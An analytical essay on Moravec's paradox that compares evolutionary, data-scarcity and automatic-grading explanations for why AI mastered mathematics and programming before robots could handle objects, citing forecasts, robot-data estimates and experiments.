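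Erdil's December 2024 list put several kinds of desk work ahead of skilled manual work. He gave no dates, so we can check the order but not measure how far off his timing was.

| Work | Erdil's forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Earlier | Right for mathematics, where AI has proved major results |
| Software engineering | Earlier | Right for much ordinary programming |
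| Novels, music and digital art | Earlier | Right for images and some songs; no bestselling novel |
| Parts of senior management that people can do remotely | Earlier, mostly by making managers more productive | Too vague to score |
| Work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Later | Right so far |

Erdil's forecast has done well, and better than that of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023, who expected a machine to wire a house before it could produce publishable theorems. But Erdil was writing more than a year later, when language models could already program and OpenAI had just announced a large jump on a very hard mathematics benchmark. He also based his forecast partly on data, noting that software engineers had published far more material to learn from than researchers had, and that managers had recorded little. The success of his list therefore doesn't show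 that the evolutionary part of his reasoning was right.

He later made a forecast with a probability, for human-level AI by 2030. He assumed that finding algorithms as good as the brain's would take some total amount of computing between what people had already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and a physical upper limit on what evolution could have used, 10⁴⁵. With every power of ten equally likely, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover

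3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

of the range. Erdil halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong, then argued that the true chance was significantly higher, because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing. The forecast isn't due yet. It also doesn't distinguish between domains, which his list does.

### Inherited structure

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador accepts that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, but in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) he argues that animals inherit much more than a general ability to learn. He points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs its own species' burrow. Learning can't explain these abilities, because the animals had too little time to learn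 them or were raised by parents that dig differently.

Zador argues that the genome stores rules for wiring the brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbors" takes a few words and can specify a network of any size. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether compact rules could also encode a useful skill. They trained a neural network with about 600,000 connection strengths to read handwritten digits, and trained a much smaller network, representing the genome, to generate those strengths. When the small network had 322 times fewer numbers than the digit reader, the reader it generated was right 94% of the time before any training of its own, compared with 98% after full training and 10% for guessing. With 1,038 times fewer numbers, accuracy was still 79%.

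This shows that a small genome can pass on real ability, though the network tested was far simpler than a brain. Zador calculates that naming the target of every connection in a brain would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome holds. The inherited structure was also narrow. When Shuvaev and colleagues used the rules for digits to start a network on pictures of clothing, it learned more slowly than a network that started from scratch.

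In Zador's view, the evolutionary explanation is partly about data. He describes evolution as a slow outer loop of learning around the learning that each animal does in its lifetime. The outer loop has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals, all of which had to move and find food, so it has had far more data on those abilities than on algebra. Engineers who train a robot from scratch have to make up for both the evolutionary learning and the lifetime learning.

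Zador also thought researchers should aim for the intelligence of a mouse first, after which human intelligence might be only a small step. Language and reason could be relatively easy, he wrote, "provided that the neural foundation is solid". Since then, however, machines have learned to converse and prove theorems without first acquiring a mouse's ability to get around, build a nest or escape a cat.

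That result also bears on an objection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Narayanan accepts that reasoning is recent but suspects that it builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and that abstract reasoning can't be learned separately from that foundation. If he is right, how recently reasoning evolved is a poor guide to how hard it is to build. The proofs of 2026 count against the strongest form of this objection, because language models have no bodies and no evolutionary past. A weaker form remains possible, because the models learned from text by people with bodies and common sense and may have picked up part of the foundation from it.

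Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, think that knowledge of the physical world learned from text is not enough for physical work. A child spends months picking things up before learning the word "heavy", whereas a language model learns the word from how people use it in text. This difference hasn't kept models from doing mathematics, but it could matter when a robot lifts a full jug.

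### Recorded data

People had written an enormous amount of text before anyone built a language model, but no comparable public stock of robot data exists. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, where a token is a short word or part of one. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) argues that people never recorded physical skills in words because everyone already has them and nobody can explain them. People don't post instructions online for how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan. The company, which develops software for robots, therefore treats the paradox as a problem of scarce data.

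Goldberg (2025), a roboticist, estimates the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. The largest set of robot recordings reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he calculates, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away. He uses this estimate to argue for finding other sources of data.

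The usual method, teleoperation, is slow. A person steers a robot through a task such as folding a towel while a computer records the camera images and the robot's joint positions. A model then learns to predict the person's next movement from each moment of the recording. Each hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the operator's time. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

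Developers have therefore turned to recording people directly. Xiaomi (2026) trained a robot model on 100,000 hours of data from portable grippers that people use without a robot, then added more than 7,200 hours from its own robots in real homes. In November 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, with head and hand tracking, from a private collection of a million hours. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, points out that ordinary video of hands doesn't record touch or the forces in the joints. The tracking makes it easier to translate a person's movements into a robot's, but doesn't supply those forces.

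Other companies collect data from robots that already do a paid job. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years' worth of recordings in four years from machines that sort packages. Touch data is the scarcest. Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), the record of a panel of Chinese robotics specialists, mentions a collection of 3,000 hours and attributes the shortage to the sensors.

| Material | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
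|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model (Goldberg) | About 880 million | 100,000 |
| All of YouTube (Goldberg) | About 310 million | 35,000 |
| NVIDIA's tracked human movements | 1 million | 114 |
| Ambi Robotics' package sorting | About 190,000 | 22 |
| Xiaomi's portable grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| Largest robot collection by August 2025 (Goldberg) | About 9,000 | 1 |
| Xiaomi's own robots in homes | 7,200 | 0.8 |
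| Touch recordings (Huxiu) | 3,000 | 0.3 |

Demand is growing quickly. *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026) reports that one American supplier of robot data was asking the video company Twelve Labs to analyze at least 7.3 million hours of footage a year. Cost is one limit. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who said an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, a million hours would cost 600 to 800 million yuan, or around $100 million.

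Hours are also a poor measure of what a robot can learn. On the panel, the robotics entrepreneur Peng Pai said that driving 100 kilometers on an almost empty road might teach a model nothing, while one plastic bag at a busy market junction could reveal a weakness. He added that nobody can yet verify how many hours a capable robot needs, because many of the targets are conversions of the amount of text that language models use. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years comes from a similar conversion, so it is only a rough estimate of the gap.

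The best evidence that data matters comes from an experiment by Physical Intelligence. The company used household chores that Benjie Holson had set as a challenge for robots, including using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. It collected under nine hours of examples for most of the chores and trained two models on them. The model that had already trained on many other robot tasks succeeded 52% of the time on average, while a model of text and images without that earlier robot training never succeeded. Both had general knowledge from the web, so the difference came from experience of other physical tasks. The company was testing its own product, but it had not chosen the tasks.

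### Answers that a computer can check

A model can also learn without examples if something can score its attempts. In mathematics, it writes many proofs of the same statement, and a program such as Lean accepts or rejects each one. In programming, it writes code, and a computer runs tests on it. Training then makes the steps in better-than-average attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely. In a simple version, the size of each adjustment depends on

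score of the attempt − average score of all the attempts.

If two out of eight proofs pass and each pass scores 1, the average is 0.25, so the two good proofs get +0.75 each and the six bad ones get −0.25 each. No person has to write or read a proof, and developers can repeat the process millions of times on thousands of computers.

If all eight proofs fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. The model must succeed occasionally before this kind of training can work, and language models first learned to do so from recorded text. This may be why they could converse before they could do research mathematics. This requirement is also an obstacle for robots. In Physical Intelligence's experiment, the model without robot training never completed a chore, so it would have learned nothing from a grader that rewarded only complete success.

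Erdil thinks a clear standard of success now helps mainly because it makes this kind of training easier, not because programmers need it to write rules.

Every part of the process is harder with physical objects. If a robot needs three minutes to fold a shirt and another minute to mess it up again, it can make 360 attempts a day. AlphaGo practiced on about a hundred million games. One robot would need about 760 years to make that many attempts, and a fleet of 1,000 would need nine months, not counting repairs. Someone must also judge whether each shirt is neat enough. Zador and colleagues add that a real robot cannot reset after an error.

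Simulation avoids the delay, but only where the simulated physics is accurate enough. Goldberg reports that it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across a surface, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. Developers are trying to extend simulation to finer work. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an NVIDIA article, describes robots practicing how to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts.

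Many kinds of office work, including legal reasoning, cannot be checked automatically. If automatic checking speeds up learning, machines should take longer to master law than mathematics, even though both are recent in evolutionary terms and lawyers have written a great deal.

### Where the explanations disagree

The table compares six abilities. The entries are judgments, especially for language.

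| Ability | Age in evolution | Recorded examples | Automatic grading | When machines managed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | Ancient | Plentiful, with labels | Yes, against the labels | About 2012 |
| Fluent conversation | Recent | Plentiful | No | 2022 |
| Proving major new theorems | Recent | Fewer | Yes | 2026 |
| Writing a bestselling novel | Recent | Plentiful | No | Not yet |
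| Running faster than the best people | Ancient | Few that suit a robot | Yes, in simulation | 2026 |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | Ancient | Scarce | Unreliable | Only for some tasks, such as folding laundry |

Ranking abilities by evolutionary age fails most clearly for object recognition. Animals have recognized objects for hundreds of millions of years, yet machines managed it a decade before fluent conversation. Data and computing power explain this order much better. Zador notes that collecting huge sets of labeled images would have been very difficult before the era of Google. Narayanan points out that researchers had established most of the ideas behind object-recognition networks in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, and attributes the remaining delay to the lack of graphics processors. The photograph-sorting contest had already run for two years when a network trained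 on such processors won it in 2012, so labeled photographs alone had not been enough.

This case fits Moravec's argument about computing power fairly well, since he expected machines to see once they had fast enough hardware. Erdil could add that naming the main object in a photograph is a small part of vision, and that models were still poor at judging depth and counting lines in 2024. But his theory would then have to predict which parts of an ancient skill are hard, and it doesn't.

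Fluent conversation fits both Erdil's account and the data explanation, because language is recent and people have recorded a vast amount of it. It fits Moravec's landscape less well, since he put social interaction on the peaks. It also shows that an ability can come early without automatic grading, because no program can score a conversation the way Lean checks a proof. The cipher test by McCoy and colleagues helps to decide between Erdil's account and the data explanation. GPT-4 decoded likely sentences more often than unlikely ones, which the contents of the training text can explain but evolution can't.

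Comparing theorems with novels helps separate the effect of grading from the effects of evolution and data. Both are recent human inventions, and people have published far more fiction than formal proof, so evolution and data would lead us to expect AI to produce the novel first, or both at about the same time. Ease of grading would lead us to expect the theorem first, which is what happened. The comparison is imperfect because a bestseller also depends on publicity and readers' tastes, but the same contrast appears between programming, where tests can check the work, and research papers, which AI agents still write poorly.

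Neither the evolutionary age of a skill nor the amount of recorded data about it easily explains robots' progress in running. Running is about as old as handling objects and at least as important for survival, and there is no large archive of the forces in a runner's legs. Yet a robot ran a half-marathon faster than any person in April 2026, while robots still struggle to handle objects in clutter. The best explanation is that walking robots can practice in simulation, where a program can easily measure speed and count falls. Better motors, longer legs and cooling also helped, and theories about learning don't cover these mechanical advantages.

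Robots handle objects badly because of both their software and their hands, which are still inferior to human ones. A person steering a robot by remote control can fold a towel with the robot's own grippers, often without feeling the cloth, so the main obstacle to tasks like that must be the software. Hardware is the main obstacle to some other tasks. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper didn't fit inside the sleeve.

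All three explanations predict that handling unfamiliar objects should come late, so its lateness alone can't decide between them. The amount of practice people need seems at first to favor evolution. A five-year-old has been awake for roughly

5 years × 365 days × 12 hours ≈ 22,000 hours

and handles objects better than any robot. Xiaomi's model had almost five times as many hours to learn from. If data were all that mattered, it should have caught up.

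But people also learn language from far less data than machines do, and language is recent. By Goldberg's estimate, a large model learns from 100,000 years of reading and viewing, about 5,000 times as much as a person of 20 could have had. If robots needed the same multiple of a five-year-old's experience, they would need

22,000 × 5,000 ≈ 110 million hours,

and NVIDIA's whole collection is less than 1% of that. Peng's doubts about converting text into hours apply to this figure too, so it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It does suggest that robots have not yet had enough data for their clumsiness to count as evidence that movement is harder to learn than language. If they were still clumsy after several hundred million varied hours, including touch, Moravec's explanation would have the better case. If they became dexterous after ten million, handling objects would have turned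 out to need less extra data than language did.
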